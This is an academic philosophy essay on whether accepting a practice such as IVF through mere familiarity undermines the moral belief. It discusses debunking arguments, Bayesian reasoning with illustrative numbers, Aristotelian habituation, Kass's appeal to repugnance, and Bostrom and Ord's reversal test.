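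White is more doubtful that origins matter in themselves. As Vavova describes his view, they are troubling only because they reveal other problems, such as disagreement. Cohen's real problem would then be that able philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him, and the woman who accepts IVF should worry about people who disagree with her, perhaps including her younger self. Vavova denies that the worry about origins reduces to these other problems. The hypnotist example seems to support her, since learning that a hypnotist gave you your belief about the capital of Maine would be alarming even if nobody had ever disputed it.

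If Vavova is right, the woman needs to know whether getting used to things leads people into moral error. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, describes two ways to discredit the source of a belief. One is to compare what it tells us with what we already know, which is how we know that tinted glasses distort colours. The other does not require knowing the truth. If a man says there are 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans, and we learn that he took the figure from the American trade deficit, we can dismiss it without knowing the real number. Those who use evolution to attack all moral knowledge have to argue in the second way, because they cannot rely on moral truths that they say nobody knows.

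Someone who criticises only habituation can use known cases. People rate the same misdeed as less unethical when they have read its description before, so at least one of the two ratings must be wrong. This is evidence of error, but the error is only a few points, and the experiments do not establish which rating is better. It gives a fair reason for doubt to someone who always saw IVF as borderline between acceptable and wrong, but little reason to most other people.

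### Where the accounts disagree

An invented case illustrates the differences. A government licenses IVF because trials show that the children are healthy, and would have banned it otherwise. A woman who has never heard of the trials gets used to IVF after the clinics open. Suppose that IVF is permissible, largely because it harms nobody.

Her belief is safe, because the regulators would have kept a harmful treatment away from her. But it is insensitive if we hold fixed the process that produced it, as philosophers often do when they apply that test. If IVF had been harmful and the clinics had opened anyway, she would have got used to it too. Korman and Locke would probably count her belief as undermined once she learns where it came from. The harmlessness of IVF helps to explain both why she accepts it and why it is permissible, but they deny that such a common explanation, which philosophers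 call a third factor, is enough to protect the belief. On Vavova's view, whether the belief is undermined should depend on what the woman knows. Learning only that she got used to IVF may give her some evidence of error, but if she also learns about the trials, she has much better evidence that she was right.

Vavova's treatment of this case seems the most sensible, because a person can only respond to the evidence she has. But Egeland may be right that no single principle underlies every good debunking argument and that each one depends on the details of the belief's history. The choice between the accounts also matters less when acceptance comes purely from habituation and nothing like the regulators supports it. Such a belief fails the sensitivity test and lacks the explanation that Korman and Locke require. It can count as safe, but only if its spread was more or less inevitable.

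The accounts also affect what the woman may say in her own defence. She might argue that IVF is permissible, that she believes it is permissible, and that getting used to it has therefore led her to the truth. This sounds like cheating, and Koon (2024) explains why in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*. Koon treats a belief's history as higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well a person can judge a subject. Someone who learns that a drug has impaired her mathematical reasoning should set her mathematical intuitions aside while she decides how far to trust them, though she can still rely on what she knows about drugs. Similarly, an astrologer cannot use astrology to prove that horoscopes are reliable.

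Korman and Locke are less worried about circularity. They point out that a general ban on it would lead to scepticism about nearly everything, since nobody can check all their sources of belief without relying on some of them. But they would not accept the woman's defence either, because once she concedes that the moral facts played no part in producing her belief, she is no longer entitled to use it as a premise.

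Either way, she has to set aside her comfort with IVF and anything she has inferred from it. If the Dutch government's acceptance of IVF came from habituation, the government would also have to set aside its argument from IVF to research embryos. She can keep the medical evidence and any moral beliefs that did not come from being used to IVF. Shafer-Landau makes the same allowance for victims of brainwashing, who may rightly keep a belief if credible evidence independent of the brainwashing also supports it.

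### If moral truth depends on our attitudes

All of this assumes that the woman could be wrong about IVF in a way that does not depend on what she or anyone else values. Kahane argues that debunkers often overlook this assumption. If people's deepest concerns make things valuable, there is no independent truth for those concerns to track, so it makes little sense to object that whatever caused the concerns does not track such a truth.

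On the crudest view of this kind, a practice is right for a person if she approves of it. On this view, IVF was wrong for the woman in 1978 and is right for her today, and she was not mistaken at either time, because getting used to IVF changed the moral facts. Korman notes that some people can answer debunkers by holding that our attitudes explain the facts instead of the other way round, much as one might think that things have their colours because of how we are disposed to see them. The drawback of the crude view is that nobody can be mistaken in thinking that what she now approves of is right for her.

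Street describes a less crude view, constructivism, on which what a person has reason to do depends on which of her value judgments would survive scrutiny in light of the others. A man who thinks he should treat outsiders worse can still be mistaken, if that judgment would not survive scrutiny in light of his other values. But a judgment is not suspect merely because its cause had nothing to do with the independent moral truth that realists believe in, since on this view that is true of every judgment.

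A constructivist could still count the origin of a verdict against it by appealing to the person's own standards. Many people believe that being used to a practice doesn't justify it, and would say so about a society that had grown used to slavery. If the woman agrees, and can find no other reason to accept IVF, her acceptance is in tension with that belief. Because this argument depends on what she values, it may fail with someone who sees nothing wrong in approving of whatever is familiar.

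As Kahane observes about debunking arguments in general, a person might then have to give up a practical moral view merely because she has changed her mind about the nature of morality. The woman could be justified in accepting IVF while she is a constructivist, and lose that justification when she becomes a realist. A debunker who doesn't want to take sides on whether realism is true can use what Korman calls the conditional form of the argument, and conclude only that realists must regard their habituated verdicts as unjustified.

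### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show how much a debunking argument can achieve. Suppose that before looking at public opinion, someone thinks the probability that a practice is permissible is 0.5. She then learns that people have come to accept it. How much this should change her estimate depends on how much more likely people are to accept the practice if it is permissible than if it is not.

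Suppose the initial probability that a practice is permissible is 0.5. If acceptance tracks moral reasons, people might accept a permissible practice with probability 0.9 and an impermissible one with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, learning that people accept the practice raises the probability that it is permissible to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.75. If acceptance is pure habituation, people might accept the practice with probability 0.8 whether or not it is permissible. Learning that they accept it then leaves the probability at 0.5.

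She usually will not know which process was at work. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that it was pure habituation, whether or not the practice is permissible. The probability of acceptance is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.84 if the practice is permissible, and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 if it is not. Given acceptance, the probability that the practice is permissible is 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.60), or about 0.58. The table adds two more cases.

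| What she assumes about acceptance | Chance of acceptance if permissible | Chance of acceptance if not | Probability that the practice is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tracks moral reasons | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 10% chance of pure habituation | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 60% chance of pure habituation | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Pure habituation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| People are drawn to what is wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

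Debunking removes the support that acceptance provided and returns her to her prior probability of 0.5. Even if she is certain that people merely got used to the practice, that cannot take her below 0.5. To go lower, she would have to believe that people are more likely to accept a practice if it is wrong, as in the last row. Proponents of the moral corruption argument believe something like this, but they need evidence for it, and the fact that people got used to IVF is not enough.

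The prior is also different from the woman's first reaction. If she disliked IVF in 1978 and now finds that familiarity explains her change of mind, she should return to whatever her other evidence supports, which may not be her original dislike. Kahane notes that debunking explanations can apply to both sides of a dispute, so that dislike may be no better founded than her later acceptance. If she has learned that the children are healthy, and thinks this four times as likely if IVF is permissible as if it is wrong, that evidence alone raises her probability that IVF is permissible from 0.5 to 0.8. It stays at 0.8 when she discards the evidence from acceptance. Someone with good independent arguments against IVF might start at 0.2 and return to 0.2, and those arguments would then be her reason for thinking IVF probably wrong.

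The second row of the table may be closer to the real situation, because there is little evidence that familiarity alone produced the acceptance of IVF. A 10% suspicion of pure habituation lowers the probability only from 0.75 to 0.72. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that a person in such a case has a reason to inquire further.

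Further inquiry is more useful for some beliefs than for others. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that if evolution explains why everyone shares an attitude, we can't cite the fact that everyone shares it as a reason to think it justified. Whether it is justified, he wrote, is "an open question, waiting to be answered". Kahane thinks this is too hopeful about beliefs that only an intuition could support, such as the belief that pain is bad in itself. If the intuition is debunked, there may be no other support to find. By contrast, a woman who discovers that she accepts IVF merely because she got used to it can still read medical records and assess arguments about embryos and reproductive autonomy, as Joyce's man can look up the battle.

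## Is habituation blind to moral reasons?

The woman needs medical records and arguments only if her comfort with IVF is not by itself a guide to whether IVF is acceptable. According to the reliability premise, it is not, because exposure would have worn down her objection whether or not IVF was acceptable. History seems to support this, since people have got used to practices that almost everyone now condemns, apparently as readily as to harmless ones.

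### Slavery, hangings, trains and life insurance

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, described how slavery changed Sophia Auld, whose household he entered as a boy. Auld had never controlled a slave before. She treated him kindly and began teaching him to read, but in time she became angrier than her husband at the sight of him with a newspaper. Britain held public hangings until 1868. When Charles Dickens watched one in London in 1849, the crowd's laughing and joking shocked him most.

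People also got used to harmless things. Trains frightened people at first, but later passengers slept on the way to work. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans condemned life insurance as gambling on a death, but by the end of the century many thought a responsible father ought to have it. If habituation responded to moral reasons, it should have worn away the scruples about insurance but not Auld's.

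These cases refute the idea that whatever we get used to must be all right. They don't establish that people get used to wrongs as readily as to harmless things. Establishing that would require comparing how often and how quickly people got used to a fair sample of both, and these four examples are hand-picked. Factors other than exposure also helped people get used to these things. Auld's husband told her that teaching a slave was unlawful and unsafe, and she had the use of an obedient servant. Americans could see that insurers paid widows.

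Sorting the examples is also circular, because it relies on our own judgments that slavery and public hanging were wrong and that trains and life insurance are not. A Marylander who had got used to slavery would have sorted them differently, and we may be making the same mistake about something we have got used to. That mistake would make habituation look more reliable than it is, because we would count a wrong that everyone has got used to as a harmless practice that people rightly came to accept.

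The circularity is not fatal, since our belief that slavery is wrong doesn't come from being used to anything. Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that debunkers must always assume something about the subject of the belief they attack. We can say that wishful thinking is a poor guide to whether a god exists only because we have some idea of what a god would be. If "god" just meant whatever makes a person feel that life has meaning, wishful thinking would be a rather good guide. A critic of habituation can likewise start from moral beliefs that hardly anyone disputes. But those beliefs cover only the easy cases, and we can still only guess how reliable habituation is in the hard ones.

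### Measuring reliability without moral assumptions

Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, proposes a way to avoid sorting practices into right and wrong. He assigns a truth ratio to each process that produces beliefs, which is the proportion of those beliefs that are true. If we have no other evidence about a belief, our confidence in it should move towards the truth ratio of the process that produced it. It is difficult to find the ratio for moral beliefs without assuming which of them are true, and Sinhababu suggests two ways to do so.

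One way to test a process is to look at the nonmoral beliefs it produces. He imagines a man called Ed who has paid to have his head frozen after death and expects a future society to revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, but says it has never been wrong about freezing his head. Ed should not trust it there either. The same test can also give us reason to trust a process. Galileo's contemporaries could check a telescope against distant objects on Earth, which gave them reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter.

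For familiarity, the most studied nonmoral case is the tendency to believe statements we have heard before. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, attribute this partly to fluency, the feeling that a statement is easy to process. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. It then follows from Bayes' rule that the probability that a fluent statement is true is just the proportion of truths among the statements a person has met. Call that proportion *t*, and let *j* be the proportion of familiar statements that the person judges true. The proportion she gets right is

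*t* × *j* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *j*).

In an experiment with 71 students, *j* was about 0.6. If 90% of what people hear is true, they are right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, which is better than guessing. If only 40% of it is true, they are right 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Reber and Unkelbach think most of what people hear is true. A pyramid, for example, has one correct height and any number of incorrect ones, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular mistake.

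Suppose that the same holds for practices, and that 90% of those a person meets are permissible. When she accepts a practice because she has got used to it, she will be right nine times in ten, so habituation is reliable by Sinhababu's measure. But a person who accepted every practice on first hearing of it would do just as well, because the 90% comes entirely from the share of practices that are permissible. Anyone could have applied that figure to IVF in 1978 without waiting to get used to it. A process can therefore have a high truth ratio and still be blind to moral reasons, if it does nothing to separate permissible practices from impermissible ones. The reliability premise is about this blindness, so a high truth ratio would not refute it.

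Believing repeated statements and getting used to wrongs are also probably not the same process. Sinhababu groups beliefs by the causal mechanism that produces them, and these mechanisms look different. Fluency makes a statement seem true, whereas leniency towards familiar misdeeds seems to come from dulled anger and can appear without any increase in belief. We may therefore learn very little about moral habituation from the 58%.

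### When two societies disagree

Sinhababu's other method uses contradictions. If a process leads some people to believe that genocide is permissible and others to believe that it is not, at least one of those beliefs is false, and we can know this without knowing which one it is.

Disagreement between societies limits the truth ratio. Let *c* be the proportion of a process's verdicts that belong to contradictory pairs, where one society holds that a practice is permissible and another holds that it isn't. Each pair contains one true verdict and one false one, so at least *c*/2 of all the verdicts are true and at least *c*/2 are false. The truth ratio must therefore lie between *c*/2 and 1 − *c*/2. If every verdict belongs to such a pair, the ratio is exactly one half, which is no better than chance. If only a fifth of them do, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

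To apply this to habituation, we need contradictory verdicts that habituation produced. These are hard to find, because habituation makes people accept practices, and accepting one practice seldom contradicts accepting another. Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what it would take for them to eat their dead fathers, as an Indian people called the Callatiae did. They said nothing would persuade them. The Callatiae were just as horrified when he asked them to burn their dead, as the Greeks did. The two peoples contradicted each other about cremation, so at most one was right. But only the Greeks had got used to cremation. The Callatiae rejected it because it was strange to them, which is novelty aversion.

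The limit therefore applies to the broader process of judging practices by whether one is used to them. On Sinhababu's approach, this could count as a single process if one mechanism produces both comfort with familiar practices and horror at unfamiliar ones, with the amount of exposure as an adjustable setting, much as brightness is for vision. Whether one mechanism produces both is a question for psychologists. If it does, the contradictions count against the horror of the Callatiae as much as against the comfort of the Greeks.

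The contradictions must also be moral. If one country's IVF clinics are careful and another's are reckless, a person who accepts IVF in the first country and a person who condemns it in the second may both be right. Sinhababu excludes such disagreements, where people share a moral view and differ only about the facts. The arithmetic behind the limit is sound, but nobody knows how large *c* is for familiarity once these disagreements are excluded.

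### Learning to see what is good

The opposing case begins with Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave things. Translators also call this process habituation, although it differs from the weakening of a reaction. In Aristotle's sense, a person habituated to sharing comes to love it.

Burnyeat (1980) argues in *Aristotle on learning to be good* that Aristotle regarded habituation as a way of acquiring moral knowledge, alongside perception and induction. Adults tell a child that it is just to share and make sure he does. At first he takes their word for it. With practice he comes to enjoy sharing for what it is, and in doing so discovers that they were right. He doesn't yet understand why, which takes argument and reflection later. But he can now say "I have learned that it is just to share my belongings with others" and mean more by it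 than a child who has only heard it. If people get used to IVF in this way, the reliability premise is false, because their growing comfort is part of coming to see that IVF is good.

But the woman who got used to IVF may have done nothing except read the newspapers. Aristotle calls a virtue a *hexis*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* explains as an active condition rather than a passive habit. Vigani's *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* illustrates active training with parents who teach a child to say "please" and "thank you". They set an example, correct the child, then ask "What do you say?", and eventually only raise an eyebrow. Each prompt makes the child stop and work out what he has missed. Vigani compares this with sport, where expert cricketers learn to predict a ball's path from the bowler's movements before the ball has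 left his hand. Players are unlikely to improve at such skills without feedback. Aristotle likewise insisted on teachers, because without them repetition may make a person worse.

A newspaper reader gets no such feedback. If her growing comfort with IVF is a mistake, nothing happens to tell her so.

In *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, Curzer (2002) disputes Burnyeat's view that pleasure drives moral progress. As Vigani explains, Curzer thinks learners improve through punishment and later through shame. If he is right, passive exposure looks even less like moral training, because it wears away the kind of discomfort through which learners are supposed to improve.

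A nurse in a fertility clinic is better placed than the newspaper reader because she carries out the treatment, talks to the couples, sees which embryos the clinic discards, and has colleagues who will object if she becomes careless. If she began with doubts and lost them over twenty years, she may well have learned something about IVF that is hard to put into words. But Sophia Auld also learned by doing, and her husband was there to correct her. Training of this kind passes on the judgment of whoever gives it. Burnyeat's child finds out that sharing is just, and can do so because the adults were right about it. It is hard to see how a child who had been taught something false would discover the error by practising it.

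### When nothing bad happens

Passive exposure could still carry information of a more modest kind. In *Mere Exposure*, the psychologist Robert Zajonc suggests that people come to like things merely from encountering them repeatedly because each encounter in which nothing unpleasant follows may signal that the thing is safe. Habituation also depends on what a person or animal is exposed to. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) reports that responses to weak stimuli fade faster and that responses to very intense ones may not fade at all. Similarly, according to the veterinary guidelines in *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*, laboratory animals can get used to a stethoscope or a thermometer, but not to extreme treatment.

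So habituation does respond to harm, but only when the harm falls on the person getting used to the practice. This limit matters a great deal morally. The people who laughed at the hanging were unharmed, and Auld was comfortable in her own house, while somebody else suffered in both cases. Train passengers, by contrast, were the people most likely to die if trains were dangerous, so their growing calm was decent evidence that trains were fairly safe.

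IVF falls between these cases. If it had made children sickly, parents would have noticed, newspapers would have reported it, and people would have had trouble getting used to IVF. That their unease faded is therefore some evidence that IVF doesn't harm children in this way. The objection that IVF destroys embryos is different, because this happens in laboratories, where the public doesn't see it. People's unease about it would probably have faded at the same rate whether or not embryos matter morally.

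Kumar and May use an example to show how a process that is blind in itself can still lead to true beliefs. A parent who punishes a child whenever the child makes her angry seems to be teaching nothing about morality. But if lying, stealing and cheating are what make her angry, the child will learn a good deal about right and wrong. Similarly, whether comfort with a practice counts as evidence depends on what would have disturbed that comfort.

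A debunker can correctly reply that healthy children are evidence, and that anyone who relies on that evidence, even without noticing, is not a case of habituation as defined here. But if habituation excludes all new evidence by definition, the reliability premise is nearly certain and the causal premise becomes much harder to establish. The debunker has to show that exposure changed the woman's mind and that none of the reassuring things she saw in those years made the difference.

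### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May think that ambitious debunking arguments in ethics generally face this problem, which they call the debunker's dilemma. Such an argument must identify an influence that is both defective and the main basis of a belief. In practice, they argue, the clearly defective influences are minor, and the major ones are not clearly defective. May also defends the dilemma in *Defending Moral Judgment*.

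The order in which people read two moral dilemmas affects their answers, though it is plainly irrelevant to which answers are right. But Kumar and May cite a meta-analysis in which about 80% of the moral intuitions exposed to such effects stayed the same. The judgments that do change tend to be unconfident ones about tricky cases. Disgust unrelated to the case is just as irrelevant, and it makes judgments slightly harsher at most. Another meta-analysis found no significant effect of disgust after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Evolution has shaped moral beliefs deeply, but it did so partly by making people care about fairness, loyalty and the suffering of others, which are relevant to morality.

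Habituation fits the pattern well. Seeing the same description of a misdeed a second time teaches people nothing about how bad it is, so its influence on their judgment is clearly defective, but it lowers their condemnation by only a few points out of 100. Living alongside IVF for forty years may have changed people's views far more, but it did so partly by giving them evidence, such as the children's health, so that influence is not clearly defective. A debunker who cites the experiments to show that familiarity is irrelevant, and the polls to show that its effect is large, is treating two different influences as one.

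Kumar and May base their dilemma on the available evidence about large and varied classes of moral belief, and they grant that a debunker could in principle escape it. One woman's acceptance of IVF is a much narrower target. If she was almost evenly torn, repetition could still be the main basis of her verdict. But a debunker would have to identify such people one at a time, and could not infer from their existence that the public generally accepts IVF for no good reason.

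### Treating like cases alike

Kahane doubted that evolutionary debunking arguments could work piecemeal, discrediting some moral beliefs while leaving most of them intact. Kumar and May think that piecemeal arguments are the only promising ones. They suggest that instead of asking why someone holds a belief, which usually has too many causes to disentangle, we should ask why she judges two similar cases differently. Their argument has this form:

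1. A certain difference between two similar cases is the main basis for a person's different verdicts on them.
2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. Therefore, she is unjustified in holding at least one of the verdicts.

They illustrate it with a man called Frank, who condemns dog fighting but accepts factory farming. If he discovers that he judges them differently only because dogs are familiar to him and farm animals are not, he has to condemn both practices or neither, unless he can find a better reason to distinguish them. If he is more confident that dog fighting is wrong than that factory farming is acceptable, he should condemn both. Familiarity makes Frank stricter here because he is familiar with the victims of dog fighting and not with the practice.

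The argument alone does not establish which verdict is the mistaken one. Kumar and May discuss a study of judges who granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before the next. Commentators often concluded that hungry judges are too harsh. The figures fit equally well with well-fed judges being too lenient. (Critics have since pointed out that the judges did not hear the cases in random order, so hunger may not be the explanation at all, and Kumar and May themselves warn against relying on one study.)

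Suppose a clinic offers IVF and a new treatment that grows eggs from a patient's skin cells. Both have the same success rate, cost, risks to mother and child, and number of lost embryos, and the evidence for this is equally strong for each. The woman accepts IVF but condemns the new treatment. On a scale from 0 to 100 for wrongness, she rates IVF at 20 and the new treatment at 60.

The argument works only if familiarity explains most of that 40-point gap. This claim is easier to test than one about what caused her view of IVF, because anything that affects both ratings equally cancels out. Researchers could invent two treatments with matching risks and benefits, choose at random which one each participant hears about for several weeks, and see whether participants prefer the one they heard about. But the largest effect of repetition in the experiments described earlier was under five points,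 about an eighth of her gap. If weeks of exposure did no more than that, something else would have to explain the rest. She may think that a child should come from an egg that grew in a woman's body, in which case her critics would have to argue against that belief.

If the test does support familiarity, the next step is to ask whether familiarity is really irrelevant. Kumar and May warn that a careless description can make a relevant difference look irrelevant. The woman may say "I'm used to IVF" when she means that doctors have followed IVF children into middle age, which would be an excellent reason to prefer it. She doesn't have that reason in this example, since the evidence for both treatments is equally good, but people often would in real life because familiar technologies usually have longer safety records.

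If she has no such reason left, she must change at least one verdict. Being used to IVF can't help her decide which, so she has to use whatever other reasons she has. If she accepts IVF because it gives infertile couples healthy children, the same reason supports the new treatment, and she should stop condemning it. If she objects to the new treatment because embryos are lost, she should stop accepting IVF, which loses just as many.

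## Does the same argument undermine the first objection?

If the woman accepts IVF today only because it is familiar, perhaps she objected to it in 1978 only because it was strange. Novelty aversion is disapproval of a practice because it is unfamiliar, and the argument against it has the same form as the argument against habituation:

1. She condemned IVF mainly because it was unfamiliar.
2. Its unfamiliarity would have put her off whether or not IVF was morally acceptable.
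3. Therefore, unless she had some other ground for condemning IVF, her condemnation was unjustified.

The second premise is easier to defend here. Fading unease about a technology can be weak evidence that the technology has hurt nobody who would complain. But every technology is unfamiliar when it arrives, so unfamiliarity cannot help anyone tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. It does give people a reason for caution, since nobody yet knows what an untried treatment will do to children. But that is a reason to test the treatment, and it no longer applies if the results are good.

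There is as little evidence for the first premise as for the claim that habituation explains acceptance. Even if the whole effect of repetition in the experiments came from people judging what was new too harshly, it was only a few points out of 100. Strangeness also did not turn most Americans against IVF, since a majority told Gallup in 1978 that they favoured it.

### Repugnance as a guide

The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks some first reactions deserve trust. In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell, and the thought of cloning a human horrified many people. Kass (1997), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, worried about how much people can get used to, and quoted Dostoevsky's murderer Raskolnikov: "man gets used to everything—the beast!" In an expanded version of the essay, Kass (1998) complained that films, cartoons and jokes had made the public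 more receptive to cloning, and that people had already got used to IVF, embryo donation and surrogate pregnancy. He distrusts acceptance that comes from familiarity, but not the horror that came before it.

Kass grants that revulsion is not an argument, but he thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom people cannot fully put into words. He says no argument can do justice to the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh, and he sees no reason to distrust the horror for that reason. He thinks the same of cloning, which he says repels people because they sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, not because it is strange. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who dismisses such widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

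Incest is a good example for Kass, because the idea is ancient and people still find it horrible. Eating human flesh is a weaker example, because the Callatiae ate their dead fathers, so this repugnance seems to depend on what people are used to. Kass also lists murder and rape, but anyone can say what is wrong with those by pointing to the victim. He offers no evidence that novelty plays no part in the repugnance at cloning. He describes how the reaction feels, but someone put off only by the strangeness of cloning might well feel the same.

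Other bioethicists have ridiculed the whole approach as "the yuck factor". According to BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor*, they object that public policy should not rest on responses that evolved to deal with dangers such as spiders. This is also a debunking argument, and it would need evidence that the horror at cloning comes from the same source as the horror at spiders.

A stronger reply is that repugnance fades too readily to be a guide. If people recoiled from IVF in 1978 because they sensed a wrong, and the wrong is still there, why do so few of them sense it now? Kass could answer that the first reaction is informative and the later calm is not, because people can stop sensing a wrong that is still there.

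But repugnance is a useful warning only if harmless practices seldom provoke it. Suppose that a new practice has a 0.5 probability of being wrong, and that 90% of wrongful new practices repel people. If only 10% of harmless ones do too, then learning that a practice repels people raises the probability that it is wrong to 0.9. If 60% of harmless ones do, the probability rises only to 0.6. Kass concedes that people now calmly accept some of yesterday's repugnances, "not always for the better", which suggests that some of them were false alarms. He doesn't say how many, and people can't identify the crucial cases from the feeling alone.

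### The record of past objections

The missing figure might come from history. *But it will happen anyway*, a 2009 Practical Ethics blog post, starts from a common remark in debates about technology, that there is no point in asking whether to develop something because it will happen anyway. As a prediction, this has some support. Strong resistance to new technologies has often faded quickly, so if a technology benefits enough people and does not provoke deep and lasting repugnance, most people will probably come to accept it. But someone who thinks the technology is wrong can reply that its acceptance would only show that people's moral sensibilities had become corrupted.

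Practical Ethics therefore prefers a different version, in which people will correctly come to see the technology as acceptable. We now see nothing wrong with many practices that people once found repugnant. If we think those people were mistaken, we should suspect that we may be mistaken about the technologies that repel us. This might make an objector less confident, though it doesn't prove the objection wrong.

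The argument uses our present verdicts to judge the old ones. Suppose that people strongly objected to 20 past technologies and now accept 16 of them. If the present verdicts are right, at least 16 of the 20 objections were mistaken, which is a poor record. But if people get used to four in five technologies whether or not anything is wrong with them, we should expect 16 of the 20 objections to fade even if all 20 were sound. In that case, we could learn from the 16 how often objections fade, but not how often they are wrong.

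The post argues that anyone who is sure a present objection is sound would, to be consistent, have to reconsider all the practices that earlier objectors condemned, which many people would find absurd. But they would also find it absurd if they had merely got used to those practices. The debunker of habituated verdicts disputes whether present acceptance is correct, so the argument cannot assume that it is.

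The choice of examples also matters, because a list of technologies that people now live with leaves out most of the objections that prevailed. Practical Ethics mentions eugenics and the experiments of Nazi doctors, which people widely denounced and still do, and abortion, where decades of legal practice in the United States did not end the dispute. One could also use slavery and public hangings to make the opposite argument, that because past generations accepted much that we condemn, we may also accept things that are wrong. This argument too assumes that our present verdicts are correct, although in these cases we have better reasons to trust them.

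The historical argument is stronger if it counts only objections that have been refuted by evidence other than acceptance. Some people feared that IVF children would be sickly, and the children turned out healthy. That gives anyone who makes a similar prediction about a new fertility treatment a reason to wait for the data. But the objection that IVF destroys embryos never depended on a prediction, so fifty years of healthy children are no evidence that it was mistaken.

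### Changing things in the other direction

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias without first deciding which past verdicts were right. They define this bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. Their evidence includes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with good service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. In the group with poor service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the better service at its higher price.

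Bostrom and Ord suspect that a similar bias makes people oppose a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Opponents could accuse them in turn of a bias in favour of the new, so they look for a test that both sides can accept. The reversal test has four steps:

1. Someone believes that changing a certain quantity, such as average intelligence, in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
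2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If so, she must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the actual one did, and she should explain why it does.
4. If she has no good explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

There may well be a good reason to leave a trait as it is. Making everybody four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to alter their clothes, buildings and vehicles. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. But Bostrom and Ord argue that neither kind of explanation works for intelligence, because the disruption from raising it would be temporary and the benefits permanent, and because human ancestors faced different demands and had less food to fuel a large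 brain.

Another of their examples is a report on medical enhancement by the President's Council on Bioethics, with a foreword by Kass. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less. It then asked whether people should want shorter lives than they have now, and said it would not favour them, but it also denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord think the council should have given a reason for opposing change in both directions.

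Kass faces a version of the test in his essay on cloning. A friend asked whether he would defend asexual reproduction because it was natural, if humans naturally reproduced that way and somebody invented sexual reproduction. Kass answers that asexual creatures could never have become human, because sexual desire is what first draws an animal's attention to others for reasons besides food or danger. This reason does not depend on what people are used to, but it is a weak reason against cloning, since a few cloned children in a world of sexual beings would grow up with the same desires as everyone else.

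The reversal test is harder to pass for people who accept a technology once it has become the status quo. Someone who has always wanted to abolish IVF passes easily, since she thinks less of it would be an improvement. Someone who accepts IVF but condemns growing eggs from skin cells has more trouble, because she wants doctors to intervene in conception no more and no less than they do now. In 1978 she would have drawn the line just before IVF, and now she draws it just after. If she cannot explain why today's line is the right one, the test gives a reason to suspect that she draws it wherever current practice happens to stop.

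### The poisoned water supply

An opponent of enhancement might say that any change from the present level of intelligence, up or down, has drawbacks or risks. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to answer this reply. In their example, a chemical has poisoned the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Years later the chemical begins to disappear. If people do nothing, they will recover from the damage, keep the benefit of the therapy, and end up more intelligent than before the poisoning. Should they put poison back into the water to prevent this?

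Almost everyone will say no. But leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned. If the first outcome is good, there is a strong case that the second is good too. People keep the status quo in the first half of the story by taking the therapy, and in the second half by letting events take their course and leaving the therapy's effects in place. Someone who approves of both choices has approved of higher intelligence along with all its costs and risks.

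Suppose, similarly, that a virus had left many couples infertile in 1978, and IVF could have brought the number of births back to normal. Some opponents of IVF would have accepted it for that purpose. Suppose also that the virus died out thirty years later, and the clinics went on helping couples who would have been infertile anyway. Should the government then close the clinics to stop births from rising above the old level? If not, it is hard to see why IVF should have needed a virus to justify it.

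But by the end of the story people have lived with IVF for thirty years, and their reluctance to close the clinics may come only from being used to them. Bostrom and Ord briefly discuss familiarity in their own example, but only as something that might make the higher intelligence less uncomfortable, an effect they think would be too small to matter. They do not consider that familiarity might distort people's judgment of whether the change was good. Their readers are fairly safe from that distortion, because they answer both questions in one sitting about a therapy that does not exist. Someone who applies the test to IVF today has had decades to get used to it. The double reversal test is therefore more useful for a technology that has not yet arrived.

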